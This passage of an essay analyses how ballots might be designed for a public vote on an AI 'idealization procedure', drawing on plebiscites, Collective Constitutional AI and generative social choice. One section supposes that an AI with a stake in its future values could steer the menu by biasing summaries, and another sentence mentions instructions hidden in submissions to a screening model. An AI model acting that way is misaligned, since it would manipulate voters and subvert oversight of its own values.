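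Pantojas-García (2026) argues in *Puerto Rico's seven status plebiscites* that the party designed this ballot to stop commonwealth from winning again. The ballot offered one version of commonwealth that stressed the island's colonial position and another that was close to independence. The Popular Democratic Party, which traditionally defends commonwealth, had written its own definition and rejected the ballot's.

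The New Progressives could reasonably defend the law's definitions. According to *The Results of the 1998 Puerto Rico Plebiscite* (Young and Miller, 1999), these were based on a bill that the US House of Representatives had passed, while the Popular Democrats' version relied on principles that a House committee had rejected. But a drafter can always make an option more likely to be carried out by removing what its supporters like about it.

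The 1998 ballot had a fifth column, "none of the above", because of an earlier lawsuit. In 1993, two voters complained that they had to abstain because they believed in none of the definitions on that year's ballot (Supreme Court of Puerto Rico, 1993). After the court ruled, the legislature added the column so that voters could reject every definition, and the Popular Democrats urged their supporters to use it.

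| Option in 1998 | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 787,900 | 50.3% |
| Statehood | 728,157 | 46.5% |
| Independence | 39,838 | 2.5% |
| Free association | 4,536 | 0.3% |
| Commonwealth, as defined on the ballot | 993 | 0.1% |
| Blank or void | 4,846 | 0.3% |

The governor claimed victory for statehood because "none of the above" was not a status. Statehood did get 94% of the votes cast for the four definitions. An official notice also presented statehood as the winner and listed "none of the above" with the blank and void ballots. In *Eudaldo Báez Galib v. Hon. Pedro Rosselló González* (Tribunal Supremo de Puerto Rico, 1999), the supreme court ordered the government to publish the certified results in full. A dissenting judge thought the dispute was about layout, since both documents showed that "none of the above" had the most votes. But the government was a poor judge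 of what the rejection meant, since it needed a court order to report it properly.

Most of the 787,900 probably wanted to keep commonwealth status. Their number was close to the 826,326 who had voted for it in 1993, and one of them told The Christian Science Monitor (*Puerto Rico's future as state remains fuzzy*, 1998) that she believed in the existing system. Others had different reasons, and the pollster John Zogby found so much protest and confusion that he thought the vote shouldn't count, according to Puerto Rico Report (2004). Young and Miller called the result inconclusive and any reading of the fifth column speculative. They wanted a new drafter, Congress, to write the next menu.

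The 2017 ballot had no fifth column for "none of the above". The Popular Democrats and the independence party objected that the government had not consulted them on the definitions, and told their supporters to stay at home. Statehood won 97% of the vote, but only 23% of registered voters took part, compared with 78% in 2012, according to *Will the vote matter?* (Venator-Santiago, 2017). Congress did not act on the result. The boycott damaged the vote's credibility, but it also let the governor quote a 97% result, and nobody can tell how many non-voters were boycotting and how many stayed at home for other reasons.

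Blank ballots are almost as easy to dismiss. In 2012, on a question about alternatives to the current status, statehood won 44.4% of all ballots, including blanks. The New Progressives quoted its share without the blanks, which was 61.2%. An organizer can prevent such disputes by deciding before the vote how to count blanks, and by printing a column for people who want to reject all the options.

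### What a rejection is worth

When the option with the most marks wins and voters cannot reject the menu, one of the drafter's options always takes effect, however much people dislike them all. A rejection column lets voters prevent this, but how far it limits the drafter depends on what happens after they reject the menu. As before, the median voter is at 50 and the fallback at 20 on the setter model's 0-to-100 scale. Suppose everyone dislikes a repeat vote as much as a 10-point move away from their favourite position.

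| If voters reject the first proposal | Furthest the drafter can go |
|---|---|
| The fallback at 20 takes effect | just under 80 |
| A new drafter offers 50 | just under 60 |
| The same drafter tries again, with the fallback at 20 | just under 90 |

Voters have a reason to wait if a new drafter will write the next menu. If the same drafter returns, they can expect a result near 80 after the delay, so they may as well accept almost 90 now. A right to reject the menu can therefore make matters worse if the same people write the next one.

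The new drafter would also have to guess what was wrong with the first menu, which can be hard. In Wagenaar's 2018 survey, only 49% of the people who planned to vote against the intelligence law liked the old law best, and 38% most wanted the strictest version of the new one. Voters who reject a menu on idealization might want to wait, want a better version of B, or never want an AI to idealize anyone's values. A follow-up question could ask which of these they meant, but someone would have to write its list of answers.

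Wagenaar's *Status Quo Bias in Multi-Option Referendum Designs* explains that more options generally weaken the fallback, while majority requirements and turnout quorums protect it. In the speed-limit experiment, 130 km/h got 32% in a straight choice against 120 and 50% against 100, but only 27% of first choices when people ranked all three. Some of that drop is expected, because a third option takes votes from the others. On the sample ballot, a majority requirement without a runoff would leave the fallback in place if each voter marked only one option. If the fallback is that the AI's developer decides alone, voters would have given the developer that power by marking so few options.

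A rejection column is also a poor substitute for having D on the menu. If the menu lists A, B, C and "none of these", and only D's 22 supporters choose the last, A still wins with 36 votes to B's 24. A final yes-or-no vote on A would let the other 64 voters refuse it, but some might accept it because they fear the developer. Even if they refused it, they would get the fallback instead of D.

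## Public input to AI rules: participants' proposals and machine-made shortlists

Voters who reject a menu still need someone to write the next one. Some AI developers have asked the public to propose or judge rules for their chatbots, and researchers have designed ways for a language model to write the shortlist. Chatbot rules are more like idealization procedures than flags or speed limits are, but none of these exercises was a binding vote.

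### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to collect rules for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trains Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, a grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic employees had curated Claude's constitution, and the company's *Collective Constitutional AI* concedes that this gave Anthropic an outsized role in choosing the model's values.

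*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The 1,002 participants resembled US adults in age, gender, income and geography. The organizers screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced off-topic proposals. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available if there were fewer, before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

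The organizers started the process with 21 seed statements, seven of which came directly from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference to the result, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. They may underestimate the effect, because the seeds were meant to show people what a suitable rule looked like, and early participants could have passed that pattern on to later ones through their own statements.

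The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates and anything hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, and reworded some statements so they could be kept. This left 275, about a quarter of the total.

Polis then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the organizers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. They kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is kept. Another with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller scores 0.67 and is dropped, although about 86% of all participants agree with it.

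Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organizers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They thought a constitution of similar length would be safer to train on. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", which left 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

A statement failed if more than 28% of either group withheld agreement, so the filter was closer to a minority veto than to the kind of majority rule described in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). It therefore worked well for rules that nearly everyone liked but badly for disputes. For example, the filter rejected both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Many idealization procedures would have to settle this kind of disagreement.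 The public constitution also had no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles, so the model had to learn how to do so in training.

| Step | What participants did | What the organizers controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | nothing | the population and the screening questions |
| Proposals | added statements | the seed statements |
| Moderation | nothing | which statements stayed, and some of their wording |
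| Selection | voted | the scoring formula and the cut-off |
| Drafting | nothing | merging and rewording |
| Training | nothing | the prompts and the weight on harmlessness |
| Evaluation | nothing | the tests |

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution shared roughly half its concepts with the company's, but emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and arithmetic (85.6% and 85.2%). The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a test of stereotypes. Anthropic found no significant difference in how harmless people thought the models were, while Huang and colleagues report a small, barely significant one.

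None of these tests measured whether the models obeyed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Anthropic also says it was probably wrong to use the same training prompts for both models, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. A rule can therefore win public support and still have little effect on the AI. After a ratification vote, whoever turned the winning text into a working system would similarly influence how much effect each rule had.

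### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI took a different approach to gathering public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. As OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains, the company selected prompts on subjective or contentious matters and generated four possible answers to each. About 1,000 people in 19 countries then ranked the answers, explained their choices, scored the answers against ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

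To find out whether people agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model apply the document to rank the same answers participants had ranked. The model's rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. This figure probably overstates agreement with the document, because the model had previously trained on data about human preferences, and some of the matches may reflect that training. OpenAI acknowledges that the training likely affected how the model interpreted the rules.

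OpenAI used two methods to turn the remaining disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a researcher studied the responses and wrote changes. In the other, a model wrote changes and tested which ones brought its rankings closer to participants'. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the AI to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method did not detect. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They did not check the final proposals with participants.

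Participants could add reasons and criteria, but not rules, and OpenAI decided what to adopt. The company had some good reasons to keep that decision. For example, its reviewers considered whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier, which someone judging a single conversation might not think about. But participants had less influence over the options than Anthropic's did, because nobody outside OpenAI could propose a rule for other participants to consider.

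OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and draft rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in collective alignment to get public feedback. These efforts also let people judge rules or comment on them, but none gives outsiders a right to put an option on the list.

### How a language model can write a representative slate

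Polis can only choose among statements that people have submitted. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process that also writes new ones. It produces a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a population's views proportionally.

The process uses a language model to predict how a person would rate any statement, based on what that person has written, and to write statements that enough people in a group would rate highly. To choose five statements for 100 people, the process looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It then removes the 20 people who rate that statement highest and repeats the search with the remaining people until it has five statements.

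Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate has a property they call balanced justified representation. In this example, each of the five statements is matched to 20 people. The slate would lack the property if there were a group of at least 20 people and a statement, even one nobody has written yet, that they would all rate at or above some level while all rating their own matched statements below it. For *n* people and *k* statements, the guarantee protects any group of at least *n*/*k* people whose views are similar enough for one statement to suit them all.

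The proof assumes that the model answers both kinds of request perfectly. It also assumes at first that the model can read everyone's opinions at once, which is impossible for a whole country. Fish and colleagues show that if the model can read the opinions of at most an eighth of the participants at a time, the number of requests needed may grow exponentially with the population. They avoid this by assuming that opinions have some structure, so that a random sample is enough. The sample size does not depend on the population, but it grows with about the fourth power of the number of statements, so doubling the slate could require a sample about 16 times as large.

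In August 2024 the researchers tried the process on abortion policy with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One hundred US residents wrote about their views, and the process produced five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated them. The researchers matched each of these people to a statement to make the average rating as high as possible, and 84 had said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

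A much simpler method did almost as well. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the written opinions and asked for five statements in a single step. Of 100 people, 78 gave that slate one of the top two ratings, six fewer than for the slate from the elaborate process. Neither slate failed the representation test when the researchers compared it with the other's statements, but they could not test it against every possible statement. Americans have also written a great deal about abortion, so a model has much more to go on when predicting their views on it than it would when predicting what people think about simulated deliberation.

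GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and they put two different ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, calculate how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to two points, the guarantee loosens by four points, which is most of the scale. If the model finds statements with only half the support that the best ones would get, a group must be twice as large to be protected.

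Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on three sets of drug reviews and a town's suggestions for improvements. It scored higher on average than four simpler methods on every dataset, though two of the 16 differences could easily be due to chance. This experiment is much weaker evidence than the abortion trial because no participant rated the results. GPT-4o scored them instead, using different instructions from those that had produced the slates. The two sets of instructions led to predictions of what people would like that agreed only weakly, so the predictions from at least one set must often have been wrong.

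### What these filters would do to the sample ballot

Suppose the organizers of a ratification vote used Anthropic's formula to score the four procedures, voters agreed with their top two choices, and the software separated the 36 who rank A first from the other 64. D, the option to wait 20 years, would score a perfect 1 because everyone ranks it first or second. A would score zero because nobody in the larger group agrees with it, and B and C would score zero because nobody in the smaller group agrees with them. Only D would remain on the menu. If voters agreed only with their first choice, all four procedures would score zero and the menu would be empty.

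A proportional slate could have the opposite result. With three places, the guarantee protects groups of 34 or more. The lone drafter's menu of A, B and C passes with this matching:

| Option | Matched voters | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | A's supporters |
| B | 33 | B's 24 supporters and 9 of D's |
| C | 33 | C's 18 supporters, 13 of D's and 2 of A's |

Only 24 voters prefer D to the option matched to them, ten fewer than a complaint requires. The slate is therefore representative by this standard, even though D would beat every option on it in a two-way vote. The standard measures whether large groups have an option on the slate that suits them, while D would win two-way votes because it is almost everyone's second choice.

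Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard called "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the machine's slate, and the slate would pass only if none of those statements showed that it was unrepresentative. This would expose a model's errors about people's views. It would not help D, because the slate of A, B and C would pass even if somebody proposed D.

D has a claim to a place if the slate is longer. With five places, a group needs only 20 members to claim one, and D has 22 supporters. If they all rate D above some level that no other text reaches, the slate must include D or something they like as much. The organizer's choice of length could therefore decide the vote. Boehmer and colleagues limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so each group gets a share of the text in proportion to its size. In a 1,000-word slate,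 D's supporters could claim a statement of up to 220 words, which might be enough to explain a 20-year wait but not the rules for a simulated deliberation. A word limit would favour D for a reason unrelated to its merits.

### Can outsiders check a machine-made shortlist?

The best argument for using an algorithm is that other people can rerun it. Huang and colleagues published their voting data and the code that built the constitution, and Fish and colleagues published their participants' answers. A critic could change the cut-off or the model and see which statements would have been selected. Nobody could do this with New Zealand's flag panel, which kept no scores. Machines are also fast. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) found that an AI-assisted method recovered many of the main themes in human analysts' reports on public opinion, though it still recommends human judgement.

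However, a rerun may not give the same slate, because Fish and colleagues used a GPT-4o setting that can produce different statements from the same request. Publishing an algorithm also doesn't take away the power of whoever sets it up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) gives an example from Grok, a chatbot whose generated context on claims about abortion had a pro-life bias. The researchers removed its written guidelines one at a time and found that without one particular guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A drafter could similarly bias a ballot summary with one sentence in a prompt that voters never see.

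*When Models Disagree* (2026) finds that different models and prompts sort the same public comments differently, and recommends keeping each model's label so that reviewers can see where the labels differ. An organizer could do the same when screening proposed procedures, and send every disputed text to a person. This would not catch a mistake that all the models made.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), the most direct test of AI summaries, collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarize them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views. This is worrying for an option like D, which only 22 of the 100 voters put first. But the size of the bias is uncertain, because a specially trained AI judge scored the summaries and its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's. General-purpose models were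 worse judges, with correlations no higher than 0.4. An organizer should therefore not rely on one AI to certify that another's summaries are fair.

The order of submissions can also affect a model's summary, because language models use text in the middle of a long document less reliably. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that summarizing debates in stages reduces this effect. Organizers could easily do the same with submissions, or shuffle them and run the summary several times.

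People may also get their say too late. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes statements that a divided group might accept. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that it generates 16 statements at a time and keeps the one that a model of the members' preferences ranks highest. The members then rank four of these winners. If each comes from a fresh batch, the machine has discarded 60 of 64 statements before anyone votes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements. It also reports the objection that the goal a designer sets already contains a view of what deliberation is for. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the same machine could be set to bring out disagreement instead of consensus. That would probably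 be better for a ballot, since voters need options that differ.

Even an honest check of a shortlist can mislead if it uses a single measure. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which is about choosing arguments to show people in a poll, finds that any one of three measures is misleading on its own: how many of the available reasons a list covers, how early it covers them, and how much of people's support it captures. The sample ballot has the same problem, since A, B and C form a proportional menu but leave out the majority-preferred option. Before publishing a shortlist, an organizer should test whether it is proportional and whether it includes the majority-preferred option.

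### Cheap drafts and floods of nominations

Language models could make it much easier to nominate a complete procedure. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) considers drafting perhaps their strongest skill in policymaking. D's supporters might have a sound idea but no lawyer or engineer to draft it. A model could ask them what happens after 20 years, who calls the next vote and what the AI may do in the meantime, then write their answers in the required form. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) makes a similar point about people who struggle with the language institutions expect, though it warns that models bring their own biases.

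In the earlier model of rival drafts, a rival with lower costs forces the first drafter closer to the middle. Cheaper drafting could have this effect, but only if drafting is the main expense, and a language model does little to reduce the cost of collecting signatures. It would help most where nomination is already open, but it can also do the most damage there.

Anyone who can generate one procedure can generate thousands. New Zealand's panel members each looked at 10,292 flags, but reading that many detailed procedures, at half an hour each, would take one person nearly three years of full-time work. An organizer would almost certainly need a machine to screen them, and would then face the problems of bias described above. Someone could also hide instructions to the screening model inside a submission. Boehmer and colleagues list this among the risks of their method, and *Large Language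 Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates such attacks with data from a British deliberation.

Flooding would also weaken a public vote on the submissions. Anthropic's participants cast about 139 votes per statement on the 275 statements that survived moderation. With 100 times as many statements, each would have had between one and two votes, too few to tell a popular statement from an unpopular one.

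The best defence against repeated submissions is to count people instead of texts. In generative social choice, each participant has the same weight however much they write, so a thousand versions of A from one person do not give A a larger share of the slate. This works only if the organizers can check that every participant is a real and separate person. The organizers could also draw participants at random, as an assembly does, and let outsiders submit texts without giving them extra weight in the selection. Limiting each verified person to one nomination, backed by a few co-signers, would reduce the number of nominations without requiring a large campaign.

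Somebody would still have to merge near-duplicates, and a machine doing this could easily harm D. It might group "wait 20 years" with "never do this", because both oppose idealization now. The merged text would then lose either the promise to reopen the question or the support of the people who wanted that promise. Anthropic's organizers merged statements without asking the people who wrote them. In a ratification vote, sponsors should have to agree to any merger, and the organizers should publish every text they reject, along with the reason.

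### An AI with a stake in the result

The AI that screens or drafts the procedures for a ratification vote might be the system that will later act on the winning one, or a closely related system, so it could be helping to choose its own future values. OpenAI's automated method already had a model propose changes to the rules for OpenAI's models, although staff made the decisions.

This could matter even if the AI isn't scheming. Huang and colleagues asked their two models about principles that appeared only in the public constitution. The model trained on that constitution tended to agree with them, while the model trained on Anthropic's tended to disagree. The researchers used a few prompts rather than a systematic test, but the models differed only in their constitutions. A model's opinion of a rule can evidently depend on whether its developer trained it to follow that rule. If a developer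 had trained its AI on something like A, the AI might sincerely judge A to be the clearest and most complete submission.

An AI that did have preferences about its future could steer the menu more deliberately, and voters might not know in which direction. It might favour D because D leaves its present values alone for 20 years, or A because A gives it more freedom to depart from what people now say they want. It could steer the menu without excluding any option, by giving the one it prefers a better summary or finding more faults in the others.

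There is a reasonable case for letting the AI system help draft the ballot anyway. It may understand better than most people how it would carry out each procedure, and it could find gaps that human drafters miss. If only the official drafter had access to it, D's supporters would be at a disadvantage. But the organizers cannot assume that the system is ready to write a fair ballot on the grounds that it can work out what humanity would want on reflection, because the vote is supposed to decide whether and how to trust it to do that.

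It would be sensible to let every sponsor use the AI to draft and criticize texts, but have people decide which options to admit, how to merge them and how to describe them on the ballot. The organizers could also ask the AI and human critics separately for the strongest objections to each procedure, then compare the lists. If the AI found many faults in procedure D and few in procedure A, while the human critics found the reverse, the organizers should tell voters before they read anything the AI had written.

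## The mechanisms compared and combined for a vote on idealization procedures

Each of these mechanisms weakens some of the drafter's powers, leaves others intact, and usually transfers part of what the drafter loses to somebody else. The costs in the last column are rough estimates for a vote in one country or province.

| Mechanism | Levers it weakens | Levers it leaves | Who gains power | Cost |
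|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition with no legal force | Leaving options off, if the authority agrees | Wording, ballot rule, fallback | The admission authority | A few weeks, little money; one more text for voters |
| Open submissions | Leaving options off at the first stage | Selection criteria, length of the shortlist, fallback | Whoever runs the filter | Several months; heavy reading for the panel, little for voters |
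| Counter-drafts by right | Leaving options off, wording, the fallback as a threat | Timing, rules on validity | Groups that can collect signatures, and whoever rules on validity | Three months to a year; sponsors pay; more questions for voters |
| Rival teams | Careless drafting of the alternatives | Omissions that all the teams share, fallback | Whoever funds the teams | Months of salaries; two or three texts for voters |
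| Citizens' assembly | The drafter's own interest in the result | Teaching, the question, fallback | Instructors and staff | About two years, perhaps C$12 million; a year of weekends for members |
| Approval ballot with a runoff | Splitting the opposition | Leaving options off, wording, fallback | Sponsors of near-copies | A second vote; voters must judge every option |
| Option to reject the menu | Forcing a choice among bad options | The fallback as a threat | Whoever writes the next menu | A whole new process if voters use it |
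| Machine-made shortlist | Unexplained choices by staff | Length of the list, prompts, fallback | Whoever sets up the model, perhaps the developer | Days, little money; outsiders must check the result |

Leaving options off the ballot may be what most helps a drafter who has a favourite. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, studied what the chair of an election can do by adding or deleting options when the chair knows every voter's preferences. If the option with the most approvals wins, deleting rivals can make the chair's favourite win. Adding options can only stop some other option from winning, because a new option doesn't change how many approvals the others have. These results assume that there is no runoff and that people approve the same options whatever else is on the ballot. The second assumption is doubtful, since someone might approve B only until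 they see D.

### Choices that come before any vote

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, raises a more general doubt about basing an AI's values on what the public thinks. He argues that society has many overall views rather than one, and that which of them an AI finds depends on three decisions: whose views count (standing), how the AI identifies them (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation).

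About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and a rule that counts only adults leaves them out. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive. Developers can make many copies of an AI, so if AIs counted, they might outvote all humans.

Measuring people's views is no easier. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from -6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from the studies' methods. If someone drives fast but thinks everyone should drive slowly, a questionnaire and a sensor in the car will record different preferences. Idealizing people's views does not avoid the problem, because a designer must still choose an idealization process and decide what to do with any contradictions it leaves.

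Combining the views can also fail. If one person thinks no amount of convenience justifies heavy pollution and another thinks nothing justifies restricting drivers, an AI that weighs views by their strength may end up giving infinite weight to two opposing views.

According to Baum, designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI or to a democratic process, since how the process handles them depends on how somebody set it up. American women, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) takes up this point and describes another approach, which would settle on principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement instead of continuously combining people's views.

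A ratification vote is closer to that approach, but Baum's argument applies both to the vote and to each procedure on the menu, because all of them contain answers to his three questions. Even with a better menu, the voters would probably be living adults, who would decide whether the "everyone" in A includes children and people not yet born.

Baum accepts that consulting society can reduce how much designers impose their own views, and even a partial reduction seems worthwhile. But voters can decide these questions only if the options answer them differently. If A, B and C all count only living humans, the drafter has decided who has standing without consulting anyone. An organizer could require every sponsor to print their answers to the three questions in the same place, allowing "not decided yet", so that voters and rival sponsors can see what all the options have in common.

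### Who certifies that a procedure is buildable

Unlike a flag design, an idealization procedure could win a public vote even though nobody knows how to build it. *Position* (2026) objects that coherent extrapolated volition "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem", and A has much the same difficulty. Somebody therefore has to judge which procedures are feasible, and the standard they apply can decide the vote.

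Suppose experts think developers could build C soon, B within ten years and A eventually. D needs little new technology. Each voter marks one option, and the top two go to a runoff.

| Test for admission | Menu | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could start now | C, D | D |
| Likely within ten years | B, C, D | D |
| Likely eventually | A, B, C, D | B |
| Likely eventually, and the text must describe a way to idealize values | A, B, C | B |

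A strict test helps D by removing its rivals. A certifier who wants B to win can apply a lenient test and reasonably defend it as giving every idea a chance.

The closest published proposal to such a process is in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026). A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, rather than a public vote, would select three constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to train models on one of the three to qualify for certain federal contracts. AI companies, research organizations and members of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures could submit texts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would certify that submissions don't lack key components or pose undue risks.

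The signature requirement is fairly low. At the share Bern requires, 100,000 signatures would be the threshold for an electorate of about 7.5 million. The centre's position is a greater danger. Frazier says that the centre would not select constitutions, but "undue risks" is broad enough to let it exclude almost anything. It would also probably play a central part in preparing the council's training material, and it could reconvene the council with sample amendments. The same officials could thus influence what members learn, which texts they see and when they reconsider. Frazier offers only a sketch, and giving these tasks to separate bodies would be easy.

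The panel could also have no veto and instead publish an estimate of when each procedure might work, leaving the choice to voters, though they would be less likely to choose an option with a discouraging estimate. Each text should specify what the AI does until its procedure is ready. Otherwise a procedure could win and the AI could still follow the developer's rules for decades, almost as if voters had rejected the menu.

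### A mistake that voters cannot take back

The canton of Bern held a second vote after its vehicle-tax vote went wrong, but a public that regretted its choice of idealization procedure might not be able to vote again. By then, a very capable AI could control so much that nobody could easily replace its procedure, or it could have influenced people so thoroughly that they no longer wanted to.

The usual answer is to make the text revisable. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. If people still disagree about values after an informed discussion, and they divide by social group rather than as individuals, the document keeps the minority's wording beside the main wording, with equal standing. This gives the next revisers an alternative to consider and lets anyone see whether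 the same group keeps losing.

This could work for the dispute over children. If A won, its text could include A2, the version that covers them, as a minority wording. It would not work for the choice between A and D, because an AI cannot both idealize people's values now and wait 20 years to do so. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, reports the related view that many contested questions have no single correct set of values for people to vote on. The public might then set limits and let AI systems represent a range of reasonable positions within them. That may suit a chatbot's answers but seems less suited to decisions an AI carries out once, for everybody.

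Frequent revision also has a drawback, because a drafter who can propose repeatedly may get results that a single vote would never produce. Under Frazier's proposal, each constitution would stand for only two years. D's 20-year interval gives a drafter fewer chances, but voters would have to live with a mistake for longer.

An organizer might instead require a two-thirds majority for anything irreversible. On the sample ballot, B and D each beat A by 64 to 36, so neither would reach two-thirds in a runoff against A, even though D is the cautious choice. To exempt D, someone would have to rule that it is reversible, which isn't obvious because the AI would be acting on some set of values for all 20 years.

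### Values that AI systems follow in the meantime

In most referendums, people know roughly what happens if they vote no, but in this one the AI would already be acting on rules that its developer wrote. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, objects that a few private firms are writing the rules of a new system without input from citizens. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* makes a similar complaint about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. On this view, the document makes Anthropic the final authority and is so thorough that questions the public should still be debating look resolved.

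The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that developers do not seem to have meaningfully adopted attempts to democratize alignment. If voters rejected the menu, they would therefore get whatever rules each developer had in force that day, and these would differ between developers.

A developer could also influence the vote without changing the menu, by changing its own rules during the campaign. In the setter model, with the median voter at 50 and the developer's current rules as the fallback at 20, a drafter can pass anything up to just under 80. Moving the rules to 40 would lower that limit to just under 60, and moving them to 10 would raise it to just under 90. A developer that disliked the official draft could therefore make it harder to pass by conceding part of what voters wanted, and one that liked the draft could make it easier to pass by threatening worse rules.

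The safest remedy is to name the fallback before anybody starts drafting, such as the developer's published rules as of a certain date. But the AI's abilities may change during a long process, and old rules could become dangerous. The developer would therefore need permission to make urgent corrections, and somebody else would have to decide which corrections were urgent.

### One combined sequence

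An organizer could combine several mechanisms so that each covers for another's weakness:

1. A law fixes the fallback, the timetable, the thresholds and the counting rule before anyone proposes an option.
2. A citizens' assembly of 160 members writes the first menu. Any option that a tenth of the members support goes on it.
3. For six months, outsiders can file complete counter-drafts with a modest number of signatures. Each goes to a poll of randomly chosen voters and joins the menu if at least 5% name it as the text they most want added.
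4. An independent panel checks only whether each text is complete and feasible. It gives written reasons, and sponsors can correct their text or appeal to a court.
5. Voters mark every option they accept, and two options go to a runoff. There, voters choose between the finalists and also state, for each, whether they prefer it to the fallback. If a majority does not prefer the runoff's winner to the fallback, the whole menu falls and a new assembly starts again.

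The sequence keeps every text whole instead of asking people to vote on separate clauses. A little evidence for this comes from *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which tested two methods of generating AI constitutions. Participants had little preference between single principles from the two methods, but they favoured whole constitutions from one of them on every measure. The paper treats even the preferred constitutions as candidates that developers should check with the people concerned.

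Suppose the assembly's instructors teach A, B and C, and nobody asks about waiting. The first menu then matches the one the lone drafter wanted. D's supporters file a counter-draft. Because 22% of voters rank D first, the counter-draft should easily pass the poll.

The panel rightly sends D back. The text rules out idealizing anyone's values for 20 years but does not specify what the AI will do instead. If the AI simply followed the developer's rules, D would be the same as the fallback except for its 20-year limit. The sponsors add that the AI will follow people's stated requests within published limits and that nobody may use it to prevent the second vote. Some of A's supporters still object that D doesn't specify how much reflection the AI simulates. The panel should overrule them, provided that its written test covers what the AI will do and who can change that, not how it idealizes values.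 If the panel wrongly upholds the objection, D's sponsors need the appeal, as the runway campaigners did in Zurich.

This example assumes that the new wording leaves everyone's rankings unchanged. If each voter marks one option, D still misses the runoff by two marks. But if just over 3% of every group also mark their second choice, D overtakes B, reaches the runoff and beats A by 64 to 36.

### A copy of A on the ballot

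A drafter who wants A can now use the signature right too, to sponsor A2. The panel has no grounds to refuse A2, because it is complete and no harder to build than A. If A's 36 supporters mark both versions and the others mark only their favourites, A and A2 get 36 marks each and B gets 24. The runoff is then between A and A2, so one of them wins even though 64 of the 100 voters rank A last.

Delemazure, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Approval with Runoff*, analyse this weakness and compare other ways to choose the finalists. In one, the first finalist is the option with the most marks, and the second is the option with the most marks from voters who did not mark the first. If A is the first finalist, marks from voters who also marked A do not help A2 reach the runoff.

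The next table shows the share of voters who must mark a second choice if D is to reach the runoff. When A2, the copy of A, is on the ballot, A's supporters mark both A and A2, so D gets extra marks only from supporters of B and C.

| How the finalists are chosen | Without A2 | With A2 |
|---|---|---|
| The two options with the most marks | just over 3% | just over 33% |
| Second finalist chosen by voters who did not mark the first | about 6.5% | about 6.5% |

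D does slightly worse under the second rule when nobody tries to manipulate the ballot, and much better when somebody does. But Delemazure and colleagues prove that any rule of this type that resists copies, even in a limited sense, will sometimes make an option lose because it gained support. This particular rule can also elect an option that every voter ranks below another. Copying still seems the greater danger here, because a drafter only has to submit one extra text, while exploiting the other faults would probably take very accurate polling.

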